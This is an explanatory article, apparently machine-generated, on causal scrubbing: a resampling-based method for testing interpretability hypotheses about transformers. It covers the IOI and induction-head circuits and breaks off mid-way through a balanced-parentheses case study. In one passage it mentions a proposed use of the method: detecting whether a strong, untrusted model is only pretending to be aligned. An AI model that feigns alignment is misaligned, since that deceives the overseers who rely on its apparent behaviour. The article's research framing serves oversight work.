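# Causal scrubbing: why few researchers used it and how it shaped the testing of interpretability hypotheses

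## Circuits, ablation and the problem of checking an explanation

Causal scrubbing is a procedure for testing an explanation of how a neural network produces a behaviour. It replaces the network's internal values in every way that the explanation implies will not harm performance, then measures how much of that performance remains. Redwood Research, an AI alignment laboratory in Berkeley, California, developed the procedure and published it in December 2022 in four online posts, one describing the method, one containing appendices and two applying it to small trained models. Few researchers used it afterwards, but later methods for testing such explanations included parts of it.

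Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out. The network has millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by hand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. A programmer can check the reconstruction by compiling it and seeing whether it behaves like the original. Explanations of neural networks usually came as a diagram with some prose, and in 2022 researchers had no agreed way to run such an explanation and compare its behavior with the network's.

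### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer adds to.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to its own and earlier positions (its attention pattern), takes a weighted mix of the information there, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP layer passes the vector at each position separately through a bank of simple nonlinear units, called neurons. After the last layer,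 a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

For interpretability the important part is the addition. Textbook descriptions stack the results $r_1, r_2, \dots$ of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and pointed out that the product equals a sum of separate contributions:

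$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_1 + W_O^{2} r_2 + \cdots$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers. A head in the tenth layer therefore reads a sum that includes the output of a head in the second layer. A researcher can replace that output with another for the tenth-layer head alone, leaving the stream unchanged for every other component.

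That makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one component to a later one if the later one reads a sum that includes the earlier one's output. The graph is slightly idealised because the model also rescales the stream before each component reads it, so changing one term affects the scale of the rest. Heads and MLP layers are still the common choice of nodes, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), but some researchers use single neurons, or features that a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) learned to pick out.

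A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. This implies that the rest of the model hardly matters for that behaviour, so they test the claim by interfering with the rest.

### Activations and ways of replacing them

An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs on a given input. A competent model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose that one component outputs a single number, which is 4 when the repeated name came second in the opening clause (as John does here) and 6 when it came first. Both kinds of sentence are equally common, so the average is 5. A later component subtracts 5 from this number, and the model answers with the first name if the result is negative and the second name if it is positive.

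| Intervention | Number in place of the 4 | Result after subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 |
| Resampling ablation | 4 or 6, from a random other sentence | −1 or +1 |
| Activation patching | 6, from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | +1 |

Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see what the model loses. In this toy case, zero ablation produces a number five times the normal size, which happens to give the right answer here but the wrong one on every sentence of the other kind. Mean ablation removes the signal but gives the later component a 0, which never occurs when the model runs normally. Resampling ablation supplies an ordinary value unrelated to the current sentence.

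Activation patching uses a value from a sentence the researcher chose deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, checks how the output changes, and repeats this for every component of interest. In the example, the patched model answers "John". The two prompts differ only in the order of the names, so the experiment finds components that carry information about that order. A component that represents only that a name should come next behaves the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

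Each of these experiments needs a measure of how much worse the model performs. The most general is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

### The case for induction heads

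An induction head is an attention head that uses repetition in text to predict the next token. If token A appeared earlier with B after it, and A now appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and worked out the mechanism from the weights. The mechanism needs two heads. A "previous-token head" in the first layer adds a record to the residual stream at B that A came just before. The induction head in the second layer, working at the new A, attends to the position with that record and copies B towards the output. One layer is not enough because the residual stream at B holds no information about A until an earlier head adds it.

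Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts better the more of a text it has seen, and they measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and offered six lines of evidence.

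Some of the evidence came from watching training. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in, the same window in which the drop in loss grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never improved much. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier than before. The researchers also zeroed heads one at a time in the small models, in more than 50,000 ablations, and in those without MLP layers almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. For large models, the evidence consisted of examples (a head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German), the known mechanism in small models, and an extrapolation from small models to large ones.

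Olsson and colleagues candidly graded each of their own arguments. They rated their best evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones, on which they had run no ablations. These grades seem fair, but they were still the researchers' opinions of their own work, and there was no common scale for combining the six different kinds of evidence.

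Even the ablation results depended on design choices. The reported ablations removed a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but kept its contribution to their attention patterns, so zeroing a previous-token head did not change where the induction head attended. Zeroing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more errors for the context to correct. There is also now evidence against the claim about large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found, again by ablation, that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Few of these heads were also induction heads.

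A comment printed with the 2022 paper reported a more direct test of the mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described two-layer models in which the team had replaced a head's real attention pattern with an idealised one based on the explanation. On a scale from 0% (the loss with the head ablated) to 100% (the original model's loss), exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match longer patterns added about 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

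### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most thorough check of a language-model circuit before causal scrubbing came from within Redwood. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

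Their explanation begins with an algorithm that a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They assigned its steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes, which they found by working backwards from the output and patching one connection at a time. Duplicate-token heads and some induction heads detect that John has occurred before. The induction heads rely on input from previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) pass the information about John to the last position, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to him. The name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the regular ones fail.

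The backup heads surprised the team. When the team knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A naive reader of that result would conclude that the name movers do very little.

To test the circuit as a whole, they kept the 26 heads and mean-ablated all the others. They computed the means over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would still contain the information that a name occurs twice. They then applied three criteria.

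- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone should perform about as well as the whole model. It reached 87% of the logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should still match after the same heads have been removed from both. Formally, with $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. This catches a circuit that leaves out a spare copy of some mechanism.
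- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is gone. All of them did, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit failed the completeness test. There are too many sets $K$ to try them all, so the team tested a selection. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small mismatches, but when the team searched step by step for the worst set, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

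Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads. Its shortfall in faithfulness was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so the faithfulness score gave no reason to prefer the fuller explanation. Removing heads at random or by class showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search. All of these tests covered only attention heads and left the MLP layers in place, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

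The three criteria don't test what the heads do, so the team devised a separate experiment for each class of heads. To check that the name movers copy names in general, for example, they applied each head's weights to name tokens and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also listed further checks for the duplicate-token and induction heads that they had left out for lack of time. Finally, they used the explanation to predict that if the model relies on spotting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. The second mention raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John caused no such rise. They conceded that someone could have thought of adding the second mention without knowing the circuit.

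### Checks made by hand

Redwood Research set out to replace these methods. *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post of its four, described existing evaluations as "ad-hoc" and gave two examples. One was the induction heads paper. The other was work on where GPT-2 stores facts, which relied on evidence that the model behaved as though an altered fact were true after researchers replaced certain activations. In each case the people who proposed the explanation also devised the test and decided what would count as passing. To judge the result, an outsider had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then rely on "researcher judgment". Redwood doubted that this could scale to larger models, subtler effects or bigger teams. It wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that the code must have and a tool generates the test cases.

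*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, adds a second, arguably more serious complaint in a footnote. Ablation is suited to testing claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each of them processes. In the IOI result, the 87% depends only on which 26 heads stay in the model, so the score would have been the same if the team had described every one of those heads wrongly.

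## The procedure and the reasoning behind it

A causal scrubbing score depends on what the researcher claims each component does, whereas the 87% for the IOI circuit does not. For example, a researcher might think that a certain head detects whether the previous token is a comma, and that nothing else about its output matters. The head's outputs on any two texts with a comma there should then be interchangeable, so the researcher can swap them and check whether the model still works. If the researcher thinks that the head does nothing useful, the replacement output can come from any text, so plain resampling ablation is a special case of causal scrubbing.

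### What counts as a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of an average. A researcher picks a dataset $D$ and a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, then tries to explain $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, the average of $f$ over the dataset. Usually $f$ runs the model and computes its loss, so each input $x$ includes the correct label. The choice of dataset determines which behaviour needs explaining. For instance, induction heads respond to near-matches as well as exact repeats, but the test covers near-matches only if the dataset contains them.

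Chan and colleagues define a hypothesis as a triple $h = (G, I, c)$.

- $G$ is a computational graph that implements $f$. It must give the same value as $f$ on every possible input, but the researcher can otherwise draw it freely, with one node per attention head, say, or one node for a whole layer.
- $I$ is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute things that the researcher has named, such as "the first digit is greater than 3".
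- $c$ is a map from the nodes of $I$ to the nodes of $G$. It sends different nodes to different nodes, and wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have an edge between the matching nodes (in mathematical terms, $c$ is an injective graph homomorphism). Each graph has one input node and one output node, and $c$ matches input with input and output with output.

The nodes of $G$ that have a partner in $I$ are the important ones. By leaving a node or an edge out of $I$, the researcher claims that it is unimportant for this behaviour.

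The map $c$ pairs nodes of $I$ with nodes of $G$ but does not translate their values, so a researcher who thinks that a head represents "greater than 3" need not specify which vector stands for yes. This makes hypotheses much easier to write down. It also makes the test weaker, because the test depends only on how each node of $I$ sorts the inputs into groups. If two inputs give the same value at a node, the matching activations in $G$ count as interchangeable. Nodes labelled "greater than 3" and "not greater than 3" sort the inputs identically, so they permit the same swaps. Chan and colleagues thought the test was still meaningful, though too weak to eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

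The interpretation does not have to solve the task perfectly. If it describes a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer, the hypothesis implies that the model gets the same inputs wrong.

### The algorithm

Given a hypothesis, the procedure works backwards from the output.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, and start at the output node of $I$.
2. Find the matching node of $G$ and list its parents, which are the nodes whose outputs it reads.
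3. For each important parent, consider all the inputs in the dataset that agree with the reference input on the value of that parent's partner in $I$. Draw one of them at random. Then carry out steps 2 to 5 for that parent, with the newly drawn input as its reference.
4. For the unimportant parents, draw a single input at random from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the node's output from the activations that steps 3 and 4 supplied. At an input node, simply return the reference input.
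6. Repeat all this for many reference inputs and average the final outputs.

The result is the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$, which should be close to the model's own average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, if the hypothesis is accurate.

Because step 3 is recursive, the swaps accumulate. A node three steps back from the output runs on an input chosen through three successive swaps, and each new input has to match the previous one only on the feature the researcher named. By the third swap, everything else about the original input has been replaced. Chan and colleagues call a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" because it rules out some swaps and allows all the others.

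In step 4, the unimportant parents of a node share one random input. If each had its own, the score would depend on an arbitrary choice in drawing $G$. An attention layer drawn as one node would get one random input, and the same layer drawn as twelve heads would get twelve. Sharing is also meant to keep the inputs to a node "somewhat reasonable" by preserving some of the correlations found in real data, though *Causal Scrubbing* expresses uncertainty about which correlations matter. Unimportant parents of different nodes get separate inputs. *Causal Scrubbing* treats other arrangements as legitimate too, but as tests of slightly different hypotheses, because a researcher who samples more inputs independently is claiming more.

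The algorithm makes all the permitted swaps at once, although making them one at a time would be simpler and would show which part of the explanation fails. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, guessed that nothing simpler would have worked. The goal was a single number for the whole explanation, and he could not see how to get one without applying every intervention together.

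### Separate copies for separate paths

The algorithm often requires one component to have two different outputs in the same run. An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. It compares the query at its own position with the key at each position it can see to set its attention pattern, then mixes the values from the positions it attends to. In the simple account of induction, the previous-token head matters for the induction head's keys but not for its values. To test this, a researcher must compute the keys using a previous-token output that agrees with the reference input, and the values using one from a random text. In the ordinary model, both are computed from the same previous-token output.

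Causal scrubbing operates on a treeified model, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If a node feeds two later nodes, the tree contains that node twice, along with everything upstream of it. Replacing an activation in the tree is the same as changing the inputs upstream of it, so a scrubbed run is a normal forward pass in which different copies of the input hold different texts. The software does not have to build the tree, because the recursive algorithm follows it one path at a time.

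The drawback is that graphs have many paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of twelve heads or skip them, then go through the MLP layer or skip it. Across the twelve layers, this gives $26^{12}$ paths from input to output, or about 95 quadrillion, even without counting token positions separately. Scrubbing does not need to follow them all, because the recursion stops at unimportant nodes. The compute it needs depends on the number of paths in $I$. An interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, each reading all three nodes in the layer before, already has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths. When a reader asked about this, Redwood Research confirmed that the compute needed is exponential in the size of the interpretation in the worst case, and mentioned several efforts to fix this.

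### A worked example

A simplified version of Chan and colleagues' example shows how the numbers are calculated. A model receives two digits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9. It should answer yes if at least one is greater than 3 and no otherwise, and it is always right. Node A checks whether $x_1$ is greater than 3, node B does the same for $x_2$, and node D combines the two results. The output node compares D's answer with the label and returns 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the model's average error is 0.

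The first case is the true hypothesis, in which A represents "$x_1 > 3$", B represents "$x_2 > 3$" and D represents "at least one of them". Suppose the reference input is (5, 1), whose label is yes. The algorithm first draws an input for D on which the answer is also yes, say (2, 8). It then draws an input for A that agrees with (2, 8) on whether $x_1 > 3$, say (0, 6), and an input for B that agrees with (2, 8) on whether $x_2 > 3$, say (7, 9). A returns no and B returns yes, so D returns yes, which matches the label even though the large digit in (5, 1) was in the other position. The same reasoning applies to every reference input, so the scrubbed error is 0.

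Now suppose a researcher believes only $x_1$ matters. Under this interpretation, A and D both compute "$x_1 > 3$" and B is unimportant, so B receives a random input. If the reference input has $x_1 > 3$, A still returns yes and the answer is right. If it has $x_1 \le 3$, which happens 40% of the time, the right answer depends on the original $x_2$, but the scrubbed model uses the $x_2$ of another input. The two $x_2$ values each exceed 3 with probability 0.6, independently, so exactly one of them does with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The scrubbed error is $0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.192$.

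An error of 0.192 means little without something to compare it with. Chan and colleagues put it on a scale called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss, and $E_{\text{random}}$ is its loss with shuffled labels, where each output is scored against the label of another random input. Shuffling gives the loss for the hypothesis that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, which is all that someone with no idea how the model works could propose. In the example, the model's answers and the labels are both yes 84% of the time, so a shuffled label disagrees with the answer with probability $2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.269$. The hypothesis that only $x_1$ matters therefore recovers $(0.192 - 0.269)/(0 - 0.269)$, or about 29%.

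The table adds a hypothesis that includes both digits but has the wrong threshold for $x_1$. The last column shows what would happen with a different baseline, a model that always answers yes and so is wrong 16% of the time.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered (0% = shuffled labels) | Loss recovered (0% = always yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1 > 3$; B: $x_2 > 3$ | 0 | 100% | 100% |
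| A: $x_1 > 5$; B: $x_2 > 3$ | 0.107 | 60% | 33% |
| A: $x_1 > 3$; B unimportant | 0.192 | 29% | −20% |
| Outputs unrelated to labels | 0.269 | 0% | −68% |

With the wrong threshold, mistakes occur only when $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 \le 3$, which has a probability of 0.24. Within that group, $x_1$ is 4 or 5 a third of the time, so the scrubbed answer and the label disagree with probability $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, and the overall error is 0.107. The hypothesis that describes node A wrongly scores 60%, while the one that describes it correctly but leaves out node B scores 29%. Unlike the IOI score, this score changes when a hypothesis is wrong about what a component does. But it also changes when a hypothesis leaves a component out, so a reader who sees only the 60% can't tell which kind of mistake caused it.

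Loss recovered is not a fraction of the model's behaviour. It can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the swaps happen to remove something that was hurting the model. A score of 50% doesn't mean that a researcher has found half of the mechanism. As the table shows, a hypothesis can recover 29% and still leave the scrubbed model doing worse than one that always answers yes. The shuffled baseline is lenient because it attaches the model's confident guesses to the wrong inputs, which is worse than a cautious guess. The difference grows when the loss penalises confident mistakes. If the model in the example gave its answers 99.9% probability, shuffling the labels would produce a loss of 1.86 nats, while always giving yes a probability of 84% would produce only 0.44. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their baseline was worse than a calibrated guess, and called the percentage "an arithmetic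 aid" for comparing losses.

"Causal Scrubbing" also considers comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's on each input, but rejects this because researchers would then have to explain the noise in the model's behavior too. For example, an untrained network with random weights does nothing interesting, but accounting for its exact outputs would require an enormous explanation. Comparing average performance over the dataset avoids this problem, but gains on some inputs can hide losses on others, which later led the method to accept some false hypotheses.

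### Rewriting the model

So far, each node has been a component such as a head. Researchers often want to make finer claims, for example that one direction in a head's output carries the information, or that a simple formula approximates what a component computes. The definition allows such claims because $G$ only has to give the same values as $f$. An activation $a$ equals $b + (a - b)$ for any $b$, so a researcher can replace the node for $a$ with one node for $b$ and another for the remainder $a - b$, and claim that only $b$ matters.

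When $b$ is the part of the activation along a chosen direction, the claim is that this direction carries everything relevant. $b$ can also be the output of a formula, in which case the claim is that the formula is good enough. Suppose a component outputs 4.1, 3.8, 5.9 and 6.2 on four sentences, and a researcher thinks it outputs 4 or 6 depending on which name came first. The remainders are 0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. Scrubbing keeps the 4 or the 6 and shuffles the remainders among the sentences. If the model performs as well as before, the remainders didn't matter to its performance. If it gets worse, they carried some information that the formula missed. In a comment on their post, one of the Redwood Research team pointed out that an MLP layer could be split into a product of two functions instead of a sum, with each scrubbed separately, though the team had never needed this.

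Rewriting also gives researchers a way to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated features at once. Suppose a model squares a mixture of two independent features with average zero:

$$(c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2)^2 = c_1^2 x_1^2 + c_2^2 x_2^2 + 2 c_1 c_2 x_1 x_2$$

If the task requires only a combination of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, the last term is interference. A researcher can give each term its own node and declare the interference unimportant, so that its value comes from another, randomly chosen input. The interference then no longer matches the current input, but it is just as large on average, and the mean squared error stays exactly the same. The hypothesis passes, and the researcher doesn't have to pretend that the interference is absent. The drawback is a larger graph, because every feature that shares a neuron needs separate nodes.

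Chan and colleagues wrote that allowing rewrites is one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach, even though it "seems like it should be quite innocuous." Some valid rewrites are faithful but explain nothing. For example, any model can be rewritten as a lookup table listing the output for every input, and a model that never makes a mistake can be rewritten as the constant zero, because its loss is always zero. There is also no general way to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the same model in incompatible ways, so one researcher cannot always add a missing detail to another's explanation and rerun the test.

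### Why resample

Zero and mean ablation were the usual choices in 2022, but Chan and colleagues rejected both. They argued that when people call a component unimportant, they should mean that the model may depend on its output being of the usual kind, but not on which input produced it. They can't mean that the output is unused, because replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck nearly any model. Resampling tests the first claim because, over many runs, the substituted activations have the same distribution as the real ones but are no longer connected to the current input.

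Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution. One problem is that they can give the model values that never occur in normal operation. For example, if a component's activations lie around a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle, and training did not determine how later layers would respond to it.

They can also shift the measured performance up or down by accident. For example, a model's numerical predictions might happen to rise when an irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation would then make the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low. Resampling removes this artificial shift because the component keeps its normal range of values.

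Finally, they remove variation that the model may rely on. The causal scrubbing paper illustrates this with a model made of three modules and trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any one of them. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over, and the researcher will conclude that M2 was doing nothing. If the researcher resamples M2 instead, M2 still produces a signal, but for the wrong input, so the model doesn't switch to M3 and its performance drops. The paper calls the example "somewhat unrealistic", but the backup name movers in the IOI circuit also hid the importance of the heads they replaced.

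They raised similar objections to causal tracing, the method used to study where GPT-2 stores facts. Causal tracing adds random noise and then restores chosen activations. The noise also takes the model away from its normal activations, and it may have no effect on a component whose activations are much larger than the noise.

I think the argument succeeds against the idea that zero or the mean is a neutral value, but resampling is not neutral either.

 

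In the dropout example, performance drops partly because M2's information is lost and partly because false information replaces it. Researchers later disagreed about which of these effects an ablation should measure. Resampling also guarantees only that each activation is ordinary on its own. If several components receive activations from different inputs, the model may never produce that combination itself.

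### The most random inputs a hypothesis allows

Chan and colleagues proved a theorem that describes which combinations arise. The theorem applies when both graphs are treeified and $I$ has placeholder nodes for the unimportant parts of $G$, so that the two trees match exactly. Each scrubbed run fills the tree's $n$ copies of the input with $n$ inputs from the dataset, so the algorithm defines a probability distribution over such combinations. According to the theorem, this distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning it is the most random one possible, under one constraint. At every node of the interpretation, the values arriving from its parents must have the same joint distribution as they would if all $n$ copies held the same input.

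In the example with digits, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the dataset. A scrubbed run under the true hypothesis would preserve whether both digits are above 3 or neither is, because node D receives both of those values. It would not preserve the equality, so A might run on (7, 7) while B runs on (5, 5). Unusual combinations of activations can still occur because the constraint applies to the features in $I$ and not to the network's real activations.

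The proof first shows that each node's input, considered alone, is distributed like the dataset. This is true of the reference input. Each later input is drawn at random from the group that agrees with the one before it, so every group comes up as often as it does in the dataset, and the later input has the dataset's distribution too. The values of any node's parents all come from a single such input, so they have their normal joint distribution and the constraint holds.

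To show that the entropy is as large as possible, the authors draw a line across the tree that separates the output from the inputs, and move it back past one node at a time. Let $b$ be the output of the node that the line passes, $\mathbf{a}$ the values that feed into it, and $\mathbf{z}$ the values on all the other edges that the line crosses. Since $\mathbf{a}$ determines $b$,

$$H(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{z}) = H(\mathbf{a}) + H(b, \mathbf{z}) - H(b) - \mathrm{MI}(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{z} \mid b)$$

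where $H$ is entropy and MI is the information that $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ share once $b$ is known. The constraint fixes $H(\mathbf{a})$ and $H(b)$, and $H(b, \mathbf{z})$ was already at its maximum before the line moved. The shared information can't be negative, and scrubbing makes it zero, because the algorithm chooses the new input using only $b$. The total is therefore as large as it can be. For a finite set of inputs, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

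Scrubbing destroys every correlation that the researcher did not name. Shlegeris similarly described the score as measuring how good the model would be if it relied only on the input correlations in the explanation. The theorem gives a principled reason for choosing this set of swaps over any other. It doesn't guarantee that a false hypothesis will score badly, since a model may do better without some of its correlations.

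This way of thinking came partly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was then developing a theory of "heuristic arguments" about neural networks. A heuristic argument rests on the assumption that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and a later argument can always overturn it. Chan and colleagues said that ARC's unpublished work had strongly influenced their perspective. They presented causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate particular considerations and did not claim that it offered the certainty of a proof. They also credited the IOI project as a strong inspiration.

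The connection with ARC helps explain why the definition doesn't require that a person be able to understand $I$. Redwood Research wrote that much of its interest lay in uses where software would handle explanations that nobody reads. One idea was to search for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions, and to judge from the structure of these explanations whether the strong model was only pretending to be aligned. ARC hoped to use properties of similar explanations in training to make models report what they know.

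### Limits that follow from the definition

Step 3 of the algorithm requires exact agreement. If a node represents a continuous quantity, an input with the value 0.50 can't replace one with 0.51, even though any sensible version of the hypothesis would allow it. Rewriting the activation as a formula plus a remainder avoids this problem in some cases. Redwood Research also experimented with a generalised version, in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap. Researchers could then search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, but the team had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses. The team also acknowledged that it was inconsistent to require perfectly permissible swaps while in practice accepting hypotheses that preserved performance only imperfectly.

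Rare inputs cause a different problem. If only one input in the dataset has a certain value at a node, the algorithm can only draw that same input again, so the swap tests nothing. Redwood Research gave the example of a text with a given first name at three specified positions and a given surname at three others. The web probably contains just one such text. The more detail a researcher puts into each node, the fewer swaps remain. In the extreme case, a hypothesis in which every node matters and contains the entire input permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100%. Researchers can avoid the problem by generating new inputs with the required property, but this is often hard for natural text.

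Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they sort the inputs into the same groups. If they usually occur together, mistaking one for the other changes the result only slightly, as with the thresholds of 3 and 5 in the example, which agree on eight digits out of ten. Confusing the features may be harmless on familiar data, but it matters if someone uses the explanation to predict the model's behavior on new data, where the features may occur separately.

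A vague hypothesis can also score as well as a detailed one. For the model with two digits, a researcher could treat everything up to D as a single node that represents "at least one digit is greater than 3". The scrubbed error is 0, the same as for the hypothesis with separate nodes for A and B, although the researcher has made no claim about how the model reaches its answer. Chan and colleagues preferred more specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not try to define specificity or include it in the score. It is therefore hard to compare the loss recovered by two hypotheses unless they are about equally detailed.

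Every swap should preserve the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is correct. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether one could also test swaps that should change the behaviour. A team member replied that something like this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could push the model far from its normal operation, where even a correct hypothesis might fail the test. Stanford University researchers working on causal abstraction, a closely related theory, do use such swaps, called interchange interventions. These can change the interpretation's output, and the researchers check whether the model's output changes to match.

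## What the authors found in small trained models

Redwood Research's team first used causal scrubbing on two models small enough to study head by head. One classifies strings of parentheses, and the other is a language model with two attention layers. For each model, the team turned an explanation that researchers had already reached by other methods into a formal hypothesis, then revised it in response to the score. One of the IOI paper's authors also ran a similar test on the circuit in GPT-2 small.

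### An algorithm for balanced parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening parenthesis can be paired with a closing one later in the string, with none left over. For example, "(())()" is balanced and "())(" is not. The team's classifier is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It takes up to 40 parentheses as input, and its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. It outputs its classification at position 0, which holds a start-of-string marker.

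The team trained the model on 100,000 strings, a few of them chosen to be difficult, but ran the scrubbing experiments only on randomly generated strings, 26% of which are balanced. The model classifies 99.99% of these correctly, with a loss of 0.0003, compared with 4.30 when the labels are shuffled.

A person could check a string by scanning it from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening parenthesis. The string is balanced if the total ends at zero and never falls below zero on the way. The team believed that the model does something equivalent with proportions. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of opening parentheses in the part of the string from position $i$ to the end. A balanced string passes two tests:

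- **Count test:** $p_1 = 0.5$, so the whole string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- **Horizon test:** $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position $i$.

The string "())(()" has three opening and three closing parentheses, so it passes the count test. It fails the horizon test because two of its last three characters, "(()", are opening parentheses.

The explanation assigned each step to a part of the model. Head 0.0 (the first head in the first layer, counting both from zero) attends evenly to its own position and all later ones, and its output encodes $p_i$. The first two MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0, and head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test fails anywhere in the string.

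The team already had a sign that this was incomplete from measuring how far head 2.0 pushed the model's answer towards "balanced" on individual strings. If the head carried only the count test, it should have pushed towards "balanced" on strings that fail only the horizon test, but on about half of them it pushed towards "unbalanced".

### Refining the explanation

The simplest hypothesis covered only the last step. For each reference string, scrubbing replaced the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with those from two other strings that agreed with the reference string on the count test. It replaced the output of head 2.1 with that from a string that agreed on the horizon test, and everything else that reached the final answer with values from a random string. Over 2,000 scrubbed inputs, the loss was 0.52, or 88% recovered on a scale where shuffled labels give 0%. Scrubbing mostly worsened performance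 on balanced strings, where the loss was 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

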